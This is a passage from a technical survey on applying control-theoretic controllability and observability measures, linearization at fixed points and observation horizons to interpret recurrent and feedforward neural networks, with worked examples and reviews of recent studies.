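Pemberton and colleagues used the covariance of states in place of $W_c$ because the two are equal in a linear network whose input is independent noise. But their noise enters every unit directly, so their estimate describes how the recurrent weights amplify disturbances in general. It cannot be used to identify directions that the network's actual inputs never reach.

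Experimenters can compute the covariance of hidden states from ordinary runs, without perturbing the model, and they usually have those states already. Unlike the classical $W_c$, this covariance reflects the real strength and timing of the inputs, which is an advantage when predicting what ablation or patching will do on similar sequences. Its dependence on the sampled inputs also makes it a poor guide to the controllable subspace, because a direction that no sampled sequence excited has zero variance even if some other input would excite it.

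For $W_o$, gradients can replace perturbations. Let $J_{ik}$ be the Jacobian of the output $k$ steps after saved state $i$ with respect to that state. Averaging over $N$ saved states gives

$$\widehat W_o = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=0}^{T}J_{ik}^\top J_{ik}.$$

Squaring has to come before averaging, because an average of unsquared Jacobians can be zero for a direction that raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others. Wang and Reid averaged unsquared Jacobians over text passages.

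A network with 512 units needs 1,024 perturbed runs per saved state to try every unit in both directions. The Jacobians instead need one backward pass for each output component at each step, which is cheap for ten outputs but not for 50,000 logits. Random projections solve this problem. The experimenter draws vectors $g_0, \dots, g_T$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, and computes the gradient $q$ of $\sum_k g_k^\top y_{t+k}$ with respect to $h_t$ in one backward pass. Then

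$$q = \sum_k J_k^\top g_k, \qquad \mathbb E[qq^\top] = \sum_k J_k^\top J_k,$$

because the cross terms average to zero. One pass per saved state therefore gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate for the whole horizon.

Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022) combined the two ideas by balancing the covariance of states against the covariance of gradients. As with the Gramians, the ranking does not depend on the units used. The method never forms an $n\times n$ matrix, because it gets the ranking from the singular values of the much smaller matrix $G^\top X$, where the columns of $X$ are sampled states with the mean subtracted and the columns of $G$ are sampled gradients. They tested it on a simulated fluid jet with about 100,000 state variables. The section on selective state-space models covers the Mamba-2 estimators GHOST and BASS.

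All these estimators require access to the hidden state. A method that Ho and Kalman published in 1966 needs only inputs and outputs. After a pulse in a linear layer, the outputs are $g_k = CA^kB$. Arranged in a Hankel matrix, in which every entry depends only on the sum of its row and column numbers, they factor into the observability matrix and the controllability matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} g_0 & g_1 & g_2 & \cdots\\ g_1 & g_2 & g_3 & \cdots\\ g_2 & g_3 & g_4 & \cdots\\ \vdots & & & \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} C\\ CA\\ CA^2\\ \vdots\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} B & AB & A^2B & \cdots\end{pmatrix}.$$

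If the Hankel matrix is large enough, its rank is the dimension of the controllable and observable part. As the matrix grows, its singular values approach the Hankel singular values. Factoring it gives $A$, $B$ and $C$ for that part, up to a change of coordinates. For the four-mode layer, $g_k = 0.9^k$, so the rank is 1 and the only nonzero Hankel singular value is 5.26. The data contain no information about the other three modes, and they do not show which combination of units carries the remaining one. In an experiment on a trained network, the method is most useful as an independent count of how many directions matter.

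| Estimator | What the experimenter needs | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Input pulses, for $W_c$ | Two runs per input component and size | Ignores the strength and timing of real inputs |
| State covariance, for $W_c$ | Ordinary runs | Covers only what the sampled inputs excite |
| State perturbations, for $W_o$ | Two runs per direction and size | Depends on size, and can create unnatural states |
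| Squared Jacobians, for $W_o$ | Backward passes | Measures only very small changes |
| Ho–Kalman | Inputs and outputs only | Assumes linearity, and misses three of Kalman's four parts |

### Trained and toy networks, 2025 and 2026

Two recent preprints apply these estimators to feedforward networks, which carry no state from one input to the next. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, treats the activations of all hidden layers together as the state. Moon sets $W_c = BB^\top$ and $W_o = C^\top C$, where $B$ is the Jacobian of the state with respect to the input and $C$ is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the state. The examples are two toy networks with four and six hidden units. Moon lists their weights but doesn't describe any training.

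Moon reports that the leading Hankel singular value of the network with six hidden units fell from 0.198 to 0.060 when the input moved to a region where many units were close to saturation. The figures for that region do not follow from the listed weights, which give a leading value of about 0.033. Saturation therefore shrinks the value by more than Moon reports.

Moon's Hankel values also measure the sensitivity of the whole network, not of individual hidden units. The nonzero eigenvalues of $BB^\top C^\top C$ are those of $(CB)(CB)^\top$, where $CB$ is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the input, so any hidden layers with the same Jacobian would give the same values. Moon counts only the last hidden layer's direct effect on the output, which gives every unit in the first layer an observability of zero, even though the first layer affects the output through the second. Yet in the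 smaller network, the unit with the highest importance score is in the first layer. The score comes from a right eigenvector of $W_cW_o$, which in this case is $B$ rescaled, so it ranks the units by how strongly the input drives them, regardless of how strongly they affect the output.

*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating separate matrices for each layer, using Jacobians from that layer to the output. Hamadouche and Hussain trained networks with four hidden layers to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10). For each layer, they computed the covariance of the activations, the averaged squared Jacobians of the logits, and a product of the two whose eigenvalues correspond to squared Hankel values. They kept enough directions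 to account for 99.99% of each matrix's eigenvalue sum.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions in the full network | 1,024 | 4,608 |
| Rank by state covariance | 998 | 4,319 |
| Rank by output Jacobians | 661 | 2,199 |
| Rank by both combined | 277 | 1,339 |
| Accuracy of the full network | 96.60% | 54.45% |
| Accuracy after projection onto the Jacobian directions | 96.60% | 54.52% |
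| Accuracy after projection onto the combined directions | 96.00% | 53.71% |
| Accuracy after deleting whole units to reach the combined ranks | 34.50% | 11.40% |
| Accuracy of a new network with the combined ranks as layer widths | 95.45% | 54.44% |

The inputs vary the hidden state along almost every direction, so low variance alone would explain few of the cases where removing a direction has no effect. On MNIST, projecting out the 363 directions with the least effect on the output left accuracy and cross-entropy (a measure of error that uses the full probabilities) unchanged to the reported precision. Of these directions, 246 are in the last layer, where one matrix maps the 256 units to ten logits, so at least 246 directions cannot affect the output.

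Projecting onto the combined directions also barely lowered accuracy, but it raised the cross-entropy on MNIST by 27%.

Deleting whole units until the layers had the same widths reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy almost to chance (10%). The unimportant directions are evidently combinations of units, as in the mixed four-mode layer, rather than single units that could be removed.

The new networks are weaker evidence about the original hidden states. They show that a network with only 277 hidden units can learn the digits, but Hamadouche and Hussain did not train networks of the same size with other layer widths for comparison, and even a linear classifier reached 90.70% on MNIST. Hamadouche and Hussain also state that their method has no worst-case error bound and that the ranks hold only for data like the sample.

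Most of this method carries over to a recurrent network if outputs over the observation horizon replace the logits. However, a feedforward network receives no input after its first layer, while later inputs to a recurrent network can turn a direction's effect on or off. Projecting a recurrent network's state at every step also repeats the same error each time, and the errors can accumulate.

A neural ODE is a network that carries a state forward in continuous time by computing the state's rate of change. Islam and Bhadani (2026), in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, trained one on 1,500 simulated runs of an electrical circuit with two state variables, current and voltage. They added the squares and product of these variables to the state, estimated Gramians for the resulting five quantities using perturbations of 0.05, and compared them with those of the true circuit. The largest eigenvalue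 of $W_c$ was 5.815 for the network and 5.782 for the circuit. The largest eigenvalue of $W_o$ was 2.703 for the network and 2.659 for the circuit. The smaller eigenvalues agreed about as closely.

This is encouraging for the estimator, but matching eigenvalues do not show that the eigenvectors match, and Islam and Bhadani report no comparison of subspaces. All the training runs used a constant input of 1 volt, so they contained no information about how the circuit responds when the voltage changes. This makes the agreement in $W_c$, which is supposed to measure the influence of the input, hard to interpret. Islam and Bhadani stress that full rank establishes controllability and observability only near the tested trajectories. Their study, like the two feedforward studies, is a single preprint.

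### How the estimates fail

*emgr* (2022), which describes a later version of the software, concludes after a decade of use that the approach typically gives an acceptable approximate answer, however complex the system. But Himpe had earlier written that the method gives workable results only if the system operates around a single steady state. Trained recurrent networks often have several steady states, and a network that reads text may never settle at any of them.

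$\widehat W_o$ can be badly distorted when the network has several stable states. If a network stores one bit by settling into one of two states, a small perturbation fades, but a larger one flips the bit and changes every later output. The estimate from the larger perturbation therefore grows with the horizon, even though the local effect is close to zero. Each estimate is correct for its own size of perturbation, but their average doesn't describe the effect of either size.

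Saturation causes the opposite error in gradient estimates. Suppose a unit's next value is $\tanh(5h)$ and $h$ is 1. The derivative is 0.0009, so the gradient estimate of the change from ablating $h$ to zero is about 0.001. The actual change is 1.0. A small Jacobian can therefore predict that a small perturbation will have little effect, but it can't predict this for an ablation, which the experimenter has to test separately at full size.

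Perturbations can also move the hidden state outside the range that the network normally visits, either by pushing a tanh unit past 1 or by breaking a relation between units, as in the mixed four-mode layer. *Comparing (Empirical-Gramian-Based) Model Order Reduction Algorithms* recommends perturbation sizes that reflect the system's operating region, but when each perturbation changes a single unit, this limits only the size of the change and does not preserve relations between units. Using differences between pairs of recorded states as perturbations comes closer to preserving these relations, and the results then apply directly to patching. However, such perturbations never test a dormant direction.

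If a direction affects the output in only 1% of contexts, a sample of 300 independent contexts will miss the effect about 5% of the time. Averaging also hides rare effects that the sample does include. An output change of 1 in one context out of 1,000 contributes about as much to $\widehat W_o$ as a change of 0.03 in every context. Recording the largest response for each direction as well as the mean distinguishes these cases.

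A covariance estimated from too few samples can show structure that is not there. With 200 hidden states from a 512-unit network, at least 313 directions will have an estimated variance of exactly zero, whatever the network does. False structure can remain even when there are more samples than units. If 100 independent units each have variance 1, the eigenvalues of a covariance estimated from 200 independent states range from about 0.09 to 2.9. With 10,000 states, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1.2. Neighboring steps of one sequence are not independent, so the effective number of samples is smaller than the number of saved states.

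No finite sample can distinguish a very small effect from zero, so when a direction seems unobservable, the experimenter can report the smallest effect the test would have detected, along with the perturbation sizes, the later inputs and the horizon.

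## Linearizing trained gated networks, 2013 to 2026

Perturbation experiments and averaged gradients show which directions affect a trained network's output, but not how the network carries a perturbation from one step to the next. Local linearization can help with this. It replaces the network near a chosen state and input by its first-order approximation, to which Kalman's theory applies. In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed linearizing at states that the network barely changes, because the same Jacobian then describes many steps in a row. Their method has four steps:

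1. Hold the input at a constant value, usually zero.
2. Start from a state that the network visited on a real sequence, and use gradient descent to reduce $q(h) = \frac1n\|F(h,0)-h\|^2$, where $n$ is the number of units. Repeat from many starting states.
3. Keep the end points with very small $q$. If $q$ is zero, the state is a fixed point. If it is small but not zero, the state is a slow point.
4. At each of these states $h^*$, compute the Jacobian $J$ of the update with respect to the previous state and the Jacobian $B$ with respect to the input.

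With $\Delta h$ for the distance from $h^*$, the network then behaves approximately like the linear layer $\Delta h_t = J\Delta h_{t-1} + Bx_t$. If $C$ is the readout, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the output $k$ steps later by

$$CJ^k\delta = \sum_a \lambda_a^k\,(Cr_a)\,(\ell_a^\top\delta).$$

This is the earlier eigenvector expansion with the readout applied, which adds a factor to each term, $Cr_a$, for the mode's effect on the output. The result is null if at least one of the three factors is close to zero in each mode. Replacing $\delta$ with $Bx$ gives the effect of an input, so a mode with $\ell_a^\top B = 0$ is uncontrollable in the linearized network, as in Gilbert's test.

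In a GRU, the gates largely determine the eigenvalues. Differentiating the GRU equations with respect to the previous state $h$ gives

$$\begin{aligned}J ={}& \operatorname{diag}(1-z) + \operatorname{diag}\big(z\odot(1-\tilde h^2)\big)\,U\,\big[\operatorname{diag}(r) + \operatorname{diag}(h\odot r\odot(1-r))\,U_r\big]\\ &+ \operatorname{diag}\big((\tilde h-h)\odot z\odot(1-z)\big)\,U_z.\end{aligned}$$

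If every update gate is 0.01, the first term alone gives eigenvalues of 0.99, or a time constant of about 100 steps. The second term can raise an eigenvalue to 0.999, which lengthens the time constant to 1,000 steps. The last term describes the effect a perturbation has by changing the update gate. It is zero at every exact fixed point, because the candidate $\tilde h$ equals the old state there. Linearizing a GRU at a fixed point therefore omits this effect, which can matter while the network is processing input.

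### The line of fixed points in sentiment networks

The study of sentiment classifiers by Maheswaranathan and colleagues remains the clearest application to trained gated networks. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, update-gate networks (which have an update gate but no reset gate) and plain recurrent networks to label text as positive or negative, using 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They compared the networks with a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. On Yelp, the gated networks classified 95.1% to 95.8% of test reviews correctly, compared with 93.4% for the bag of words. On IMDB, every network did slightly worse than the bag of words.

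Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 states in each network with $q$ below $10^{-8}$. In such a state, a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per step, so at constant speed it would drift by less than 0.02 over an average Yelp review. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, these states lay close to a single curve whose main direction matched the readout vector. When they started the network from a state it had visited and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. Control theorists and neuroscientists call such a curve a line attractor. The state quickly returns to the line after a push away from it, but a push along the line moves the state to a new position, where it stays.

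The eigenvalues fit this description, since nearly all modes were stable and only a few had eigenvalues close to 1 in absolute value. To see how words affect the slowest mode, Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed $\ell_1^\top Bx$, where $\ell_1$ is that mode's left eigenvector, for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words chosen by their weights in the bag-of-words classifier. All along the line, positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. The right eigenvector $r_1$ pointed along the line far more closely than random vectors did. A positive or negative word therefore moves the state a little along the line, later words add to the movement, and the readout measures the final position.

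These classifiers read only the last state, so a perturbation affects the answer only through what survives to the end of the review. A perturbation made 100 tokens before the end keeps about 90% of its size in the slowest mode, which has a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and 37% in each of the next two, which have time constants of about 100. In a mode with a time constant of five tokens, it keeps about two billionths. Perturbations along most directions should therefore have no detectable effect early in a review, even if the same perturbations change the answer when made just before the end.

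The predictions hold only as far as the linear approximation does. Its relative error in predicting the next state was about 10%. Over many steps, the errors accumulated until the linearized trajectory diverged from the real one, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so linear dynamics can do most of the task, but not the ones obtained from the Jacobians. The line attractor also doesn't account for everything the networks do, such as how they handle "not" before an adjective. Most of the other networks had the same line attractor, although the plain network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

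### Several classes

In general, a network needs $N-1$ dimensions to hold the evidence for $N$ exclusive classes, so a line is enough only for two. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, began with an artificial language that has one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. The correct label is the class whose word occurs most often. With three classes, the states of a trained GRU filled an equilateral triangle, and two directions held more than 97% of the variance. Two dimensions are enough because only the differences between the three counts affect the label. Adding one evidence word for every class leaves those differences unchanged, so a network can discard that direction.

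Networks trained on news articles and encyclopedia entries had the same structure in less symmetric form. They had two slow modes for three classes and three for four, and the corresponding right eigenvectors lay within the set of fixed points. Networks trained on five-class star ratings had only two slow modes because the ratings are ordered. When a text could carry several labels, the fixed points formed a shape like a hypercube. A singular value decomposition of the word counts per class predicted the number of dimensions without any network, although strong weight regularization lowered the number in trained networks and weak regularization raised it. An experimenter can therefore use the training data to estimate how many directions should retain an early perturbation.

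The arrangement of the fixed points is less predictable on other tasks. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained recurrent networks to recognize what a user wants from a query such as "add this song to my playlist". On the SNIPS dataset, which has about equally many queries for each intent, the states again stayed close to a low-dimensional surface. Trajectories ended in separate outer regions, one for each intent, in the directions of the readout vectors. The number and type of fixed points depended on the network's parameters and on whether it was an LSTM or a GRU, so a line or triangle of fixed points can't be assumed without checking each network.

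On ATIS, the regions for rare intents deteriorated. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues distinguish two possible faults. The states for two intents may overlap, or they may be well separated in a direction that the readout does not use. To describe the second fault, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the centers of the two regions, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the readout vectors of the two intents. If $(w_1-w_2)^\top\Delta = 0$, patching a final state from one center to the other does not change the difference between the two intents' logits, although a separate classifier could easily tell the states apart. The evidence for these faults comes from a single preprint.

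### Linearizing along a run

Instead of a fixed point, the experimenter can linearize at the states that the network actually visits. Let $J_t$ and $B_t$ be the Jacobians of the update at step $t$ of a run, and $C_t$ the Jacobian of the readout. For a small perturbation $\delta$ at step $t$, the output $k$ steps later changes by $C_{t+k}J_{t+k}\cdots J_{t+1}\delta$. Summing squares as before gives Gramians that change over time:

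$$W_o(t) = C_t^\top C_t + J_{t+1}^\top W_o(t+1)J_{t+1}, \qquad W_c(t) = B_tB_t^\top + J_tW_c(t-1)J_t^\top.$$

The first recursion runs backwards from the end of the sequence, and the second runs forwards from zero. In a linear layer with constant matrices, they approach the solutions of the Lyapunov equations far from both ends of a long sequence.

For a classifier that computes one number from the last state, $W_o(t)$ is $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of that number with respect to $h_t$. For a given text, a perturbation to $h_t$ changes the output, to first order, only through its component along $g$. If the rest of the run stays close to one fixed point of the sentiment network, $g$ is nearly parallel to $\ell_1$, because the other modes fade. A different continuation of the text can give a different $g$, so the one-dimensional result applies to each text separately.

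Linearizing at a fixed point can be inaccurate when the state lies between several fixed points, because the prediction depends on which one is used. For example, a single unit with the update $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. The linearization at 0 multiplies a perturbation by 2 at each step, and the one at 0.96 multiplies it by 0.17. An experimenter who always uses the nearest fixed point will therefore predict a factor of 2 at $h=0.47$ and 0.17 at $h=0.49$, although the actual factor is about 0.9 at both.

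The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies linearizing near a fixed point, but it excludes eigenvalues with absolute value exactly 1, and a perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo point out this limitation in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), and add that it has not caused major problems in practice.

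Linearizing along the run is exact for very small perturbations to that run, but it gives up the simple interpretation of eigenvalues. Suppose the Jacobians alternate between

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has only the eigenvalue 0 and, applied repeatedly on its own, would erase any perturbation within two steps. But alternating them can multiply a perturbation by 4 every two steps. A time constant computed from one step's Jacobian can therefore be badly wrong when the Jacobian changes from token to token. The product of the Jacobians gives the correct first-order answer, as do the Gramians above.

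Some networks do not stay near their fixed points. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained plain ReLU networks to turn random noise into sequences with the statistics of a hidden Markov model. Such a model jumps at random between a few hidden conditions, each with its own output probabilities. Without input, every trained network settled at a single fixed point, rather than having one for each condition. With noise, the state moved around a closed orbit that contained slow regions with different output probabilities.

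Torre and colleagues computed Jacobians at states along the orbit. In the slow regions, almost every direction contracted. Zones just beyond these regions had a few expanding directions, and from there the state jumped quickly and almost deterministically to the next slow region. In the network for a two-condition model, two groups of three units started these jumps. The inputs to these units' activation functions were strongly negative in the slow regions, close to zero in the expanding zones, and positive during the jumps.

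They tested this account by intervention. Setting one of these groups to zero, or removing the noise that reached it through a larger population of units, trapped the state in its current slow region. Doubling either the group's activity or that noise made the state overshoot. The state kept switching between regions after control interventions on units outside the larger population. Ablating the group for a single step can prevent a jump if it is done as the jump starts, but it has no effect in the middle of a slow region, where the group's ReLU units have negative arguments and are already zero.

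### Training a network together with its linearization

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo offer a way around the choice of fixed point. They train the nonlinear network together with a switching linear model, which has its own state $s_t$, and a small auxiliary network $E$ that picks the point to linearize around:

$$e_t = E(s_{t-1}), \qquad s_t = e_t + J(e_t)(s_{t-1}-e_t) + B(e_t)\,x_t.$$

$J$ and $B$ are the Jacobians of the nonlinear network, so the two models share weights. The training loss has four terms. Two penalize errors on the task, one for each model. The third penalizes points $e_t$ that are not fixed points, and the fourth penalizes differences between $s_t$ and $h_t$.

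Smith and colleagues compared the result with ordinary linearization at the nearest fixed point of a normally trained network. The error is the distance between the real and approximate states, divided by the length of the real state.

| Task | Network | Nearest fixed point, one step ahead | Switching model, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember three bits | GRU, 100 units | 0.290 | 0.036 |
| Add up one of two inputs, depending on context | Plain network, 128 units | 0.385 | 0.009 |

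The older method had an advantage in this comparison because it started each prediction from the true previous state to keep its errors from accumulating. The switching model ran through whole trials without correction and was still far more accurate.

Joint training can change the network under study. On the three-bit task, the jointly trained GRU used a different arrangement of fixed points from the ordinary one. The arrangement also changed when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU. On the second task, the arrangement stayed much the same. The method therefore suits someone who is free to train a network that is easy to analyze, but for an existing network, such as a deployed language model, it may describe a different solution from the one the network uses.

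In a third test, they fitted a model containing a GRU to recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The switching model used the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of every trial, so it was in effect one linear system. Its controllable subspace therefore does not depend on the state, and Kalman's rank test is enough to find it.

### Before or after the nonlinearity

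An experimenter also has to choose which variable to linearize. A plain network computes an argument $a_t = Uh_{t-1} + u_t$ for each unit, where $u_t$ is the weighted input, and then a value $h_t = \tanh(a_t)$. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs)*, compare the two versions. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the slopes of tanh at the fixed point. Then

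$$\Delta a_t = UD\,\Delta a_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad \Delta h_t = DU\,\Delta h_{t-1} + Du_t.$$

$DU$ and $UD$ describe the same motion, because $\Delta h = D\Delta a$ to first order, and they have the same eigenvalues. If $\ell$ is a left eigenvector of $DU$, then $D\ell$ is a left eigenvector of $UD$. If $r$ is a right eigenvector of $UD$, then $Dr$ is a right eigenvector of $DU$.

The two equations differ in where a change of context appears. Suppose a constant context input moves a unit's argument from 0 to 2, which lowers the slope of tanh from 1 to 0.07. An additional input of 0.1 raises the argument by 0.1 in both contexts, but it raises the unit's value by 0.1 when the argument starts at 0 and by 0.007 when it starts at 2. In the second equation, context therefore changes the effect of the input. In the first, the input term is always $u_t$, and the same change is included in the matrix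 $UD$ and its left eigenvectors. Pagan and colleagues note that Mante and colleagues, in a 2013 study of context-dependent decisions, linearized before the nonlinearity and so did not examine changes in the input's effect.

When all slopes are nonzero, $D$ only changes coordinates, so the Hankel singular values at the fixed point are the same in both versions. The controllability and observability Gramians differ, and so does the size of a perturbation. Adding 1 to a saturated unit's argument hardly changes its value, so it is a much smaller intervention than adding 1 to the value directly. Reports of perturbation experiments should therefore specify whether the experimenter changed the argument or the value.

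### Directions that the weights write and inputs can steer

Linearization can also show how much of a network's weight matrix its task requires. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022), Krause, Cook and colleagues studied plain 100-unit tanh networks that either integrated one of two inputs, depending on context, or generated sine waves. Fewer than ten directions accounted for over 95% of the variance in activity, although the recurrent matrix $U$ had substantial weight in nearly all directions.

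To find the important directions, they removed a direction $v$ from the recurrent weights' output, replacing $U$ with $U - vv^\top U$, and measured how far the next state moved. They called the directions with the largest effect operative dimensions. At a single state with unit values $h$, the movement is proportional to $|v^\top Uh|$, so the most operative direction is that of the recurrent input $Uh$, and directions perpendicular to it have no effect. Combining more than 100 states along the average trajectories therefore ranks directions by how strongly the recurrent weights drive them, without taking the readout into account.

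| Directions needed | Context task | Sine waves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by the singular values of the weights | 88 | 86 |
| Operative, removed from what the weights write | 15 | 29 |
| Operative, removed from what the weights read | 27 | 41 |

The numbers in the first row are for one example network per task. Krause and colleagues counted performance as restored when the error was at most four times the full network's, so the small networks need not match the original exactly. The third row is closest to a state ablation, because setting the weights' response to a direction to zero has the same effect on the next state as deleting that direction from $h$ before the recurrent step.

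With directions ordered by singular value, a network with the first 60 reached the correct end point in both test conditions, but adding the 61st sent the state to the wrong end point in one of them. The extra direction changed the dynamics only slightly, but it did so near the start of the trial, when a small change in the state can determine which end point it reaches. A large effect on the output in an ablation study therefore need not mean that the direction carries much information.

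The operative dimensions also depended on the sampled states. Sampling states at random gave much worse approximations than sampling them along the network's trajectories. Dimensions computed from trials in one context worked poorly in the other, while dimensions computed from trials with one choice worked fairly well for the opposite choice. An ablation that has no effect in one context may therefore disable the network in another.

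While Krause and colleagues measured what the recurrent weights drive, Gurnani, Liu and Brunton (2026), in *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, measured where inputs can steer the state. They simulated a brain–computer interface, in which a fixed readout of a ReLU network's activity moves a cursor and the network receives the cursor's error as feedback. At 300 or more states along its trajectories, they built a matrix from the blocks

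$$B,\quad UDB,\quad (UD)^2B,\quad \dots$$

and one further column for the network's own drift. Here $B$ contains the input weights and $D$ the slopes of the units at that state. This is Kalman's controllability matrix with the local Jacobian, before the nonlinearity, in place of $A$. Its singular values measure how strongly inputs can move the state in each direction. They fell steeply, and typically about ten directions accounted for 90% of the sum of their squares. The spectra were very similar from state to state.

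Gurnani and colleagues then replaced the readout and retrained only the input weights. They tested 170 readouts within the subspace that held most of the original activity and 135 that lay partly outside it. Relative to a readout fitted to the original activity, the median overlap with the controllable directions was 0.71 for the first kind and 0.29 for the second. After retraining, the networks recovered a median of 90% of the lost performance with the first kind and 40% with the second. Controllability and the change in the feedback-driven dynamics together explained 52% of the variation in learning speed, compared with 19% to 26% for models based on variance and angles. Because the change in dynamics is known only after retraining, the 52% does not measure how well one could forecast learning.

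The study by Gurnani and colleagues is a preprint that *eLife* has published with reviews but that they have not yet revised, and its networks have no gates. It directly tests whether variance or controllability matters more by comparing networks that received feedback through either 4 or 12 channels. Activity during the original task was similarly low-dimensional in both, so a covariance matrix from ordinary runs would hardly have distinguished them. With 12 channels, inputs could steer the state in more directions, and the networks learned readouts both inside and outside the original subspace well. The networks with 4 channels learned readouts outside that subspace poorly, even when the network that produced the feedback had more trainable weights.

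## Delayed effects and how long to watch the output, 2014 to 2024

Linearization predicts the output change at every step after a perturbation, but an experimenter has to stop watching at some point. Stopping too early can turn a delayed effect into a null result. Take three units in a chain, with the third unit's value as the output:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

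Adding 1 to the first unit changes neither the current output nor the next one. The third output rises by 1, and then the perturbation leaves the chain. An experimenter who recorded only the first two outputs would wrongly conclude that the first unit has no effect.

The observation horizon $T$ enters the observability Gramian as the upper limit of its sum:

$$W_o^{(T)} = \sum_{k=0}^{T}(A^\top)^kC^\top CA^k.$$

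The kernel of this matrix contains every direction that has no effect within $T$ steps. In the chain, $W_o^{(0)}$ is $\operatorname{diag}(0,0,1)$, $W_o^{(1)}$ is $\operatorname{diag}(0,1,1)$, and $W_o^{(2)}$ is the identity. The subspace that appears to have no effect therefore has dimension two at $T=0$, one at $T=1$, and zero at $T=2$. This subspace cannot grow with $T$, because each further step adds a square to $\delta^\top W_o^{(T)}\delta$. By Kalman's $n$-step bound, it stops shrinking by $T=n-1$. The matrix $C^\top C$ that Moon uses as an observability Gramian is the case $T=0$, so in a recurrent network it would miss every delayed effect.

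The $n$-step bound guarantees only that an effect will have begun by then. Suppose a slow unit $s$ leaks into a unit $r$ whose value is the output:

$$s_t = 0.99\,s_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = 0.5\,r_{t-1} + 0.01\,s_{t-1}.$$

Adding 1 to $s$ never changes the output by more than 0.019, but the change lasts for hundreds of steps. With two units, $T=1$ is enough to prove that the effect is not zero, but only 0.5% of the summed squared output change has occurred by then, and reaching 90% takes about 117 steps. If the experimenter can detect only effects above some size, the subspace that appears not to affect the output can keep shrinking long after step $n-1$.

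### Perturbations that grow before they fade

A delayed effect can also be much larger than the perturbation that caused it. In the next network, unit $a$ drives unit $b$ strongly, $b$ has no influence on $a$, and $b$ is the output:

$$a_t = 0.8\,a_{t-1}, \qquad b_t = 0.8\,b_{t-1} + 2\,a_{t-1}.$$

Adding 1 to $a$ changes the output $k$ steps later by $2k\cdot0.8^{k-1}$. Both eigenvalues are 0.8, so from them alone one would expect the change to decay as $0.8^k$.

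| Steps after the perturbation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output change | 0 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.58 |
| $0.8^k$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

The summed squared change is 141 for a perturbation of $a$ and 2.8 for an equal perturbation of $b$. An experimenter who looked only at the current output would rank $b$ above $a$.

*Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) attributes such growth to eigenvectors that are not perpendicular. A stable matrix with a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, called a normal matrix, shrinks every perturbation from the first step. In a non-normal matrix, large contributions from several eigenvectors can cancel at first, then stop cancelling as they decay at different rates. Chains are an extreme case. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) describes how a signal travelling down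 a chain grows or shrinks according to the weights along it. If both weights in the three-unit chain are 3, the output changes by 9, even though all three eigenvalues are zero.

Stronger coupling produces larger peaks. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) shows analytically that the peak amplification of a strongly non-normal two-dimensional network grows linearly with a measure of its non-normality. In the example, doubling the weight from $a$ to $b$ doubles the peak. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports trained weight matrices that were non-normal enough to amplify activity temporarily, although the tasks did not seem to require it.

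### Preparing a movement without making it

Neuroscientists found directions with delayed effects in the motor cortex, a brain area that drives the muscles. Its neurons change their firing well before a movement begins, yet the muscles hardly respond. The standard explanation was that preparatory activity is a weaker version of movement activity and stays below a threshold. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* discusses two alternatives. Undiscovered inhibitory neurons might act as gates, or preparatory activity might stay within the receiving area's null space, the set of activity patterns to which that area does not respond.

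In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) tested whether the brain can prepare a movement without causing it because the preparatory activity's effects on the muscles cancel. They recorded from the primary motor cortex, and from the dorsal premotor cortex that sends signals to it, as monkeys saw a target, waited for a cue, and then reached. While the monkeys held still, the changes in motor cortical activity cancelled in the combinations of neurons that drive the muscles. A similar cancellation between the two areas largely explained why the motor cortex shows only a weakened form of the premotor cortex's preparatory activity.

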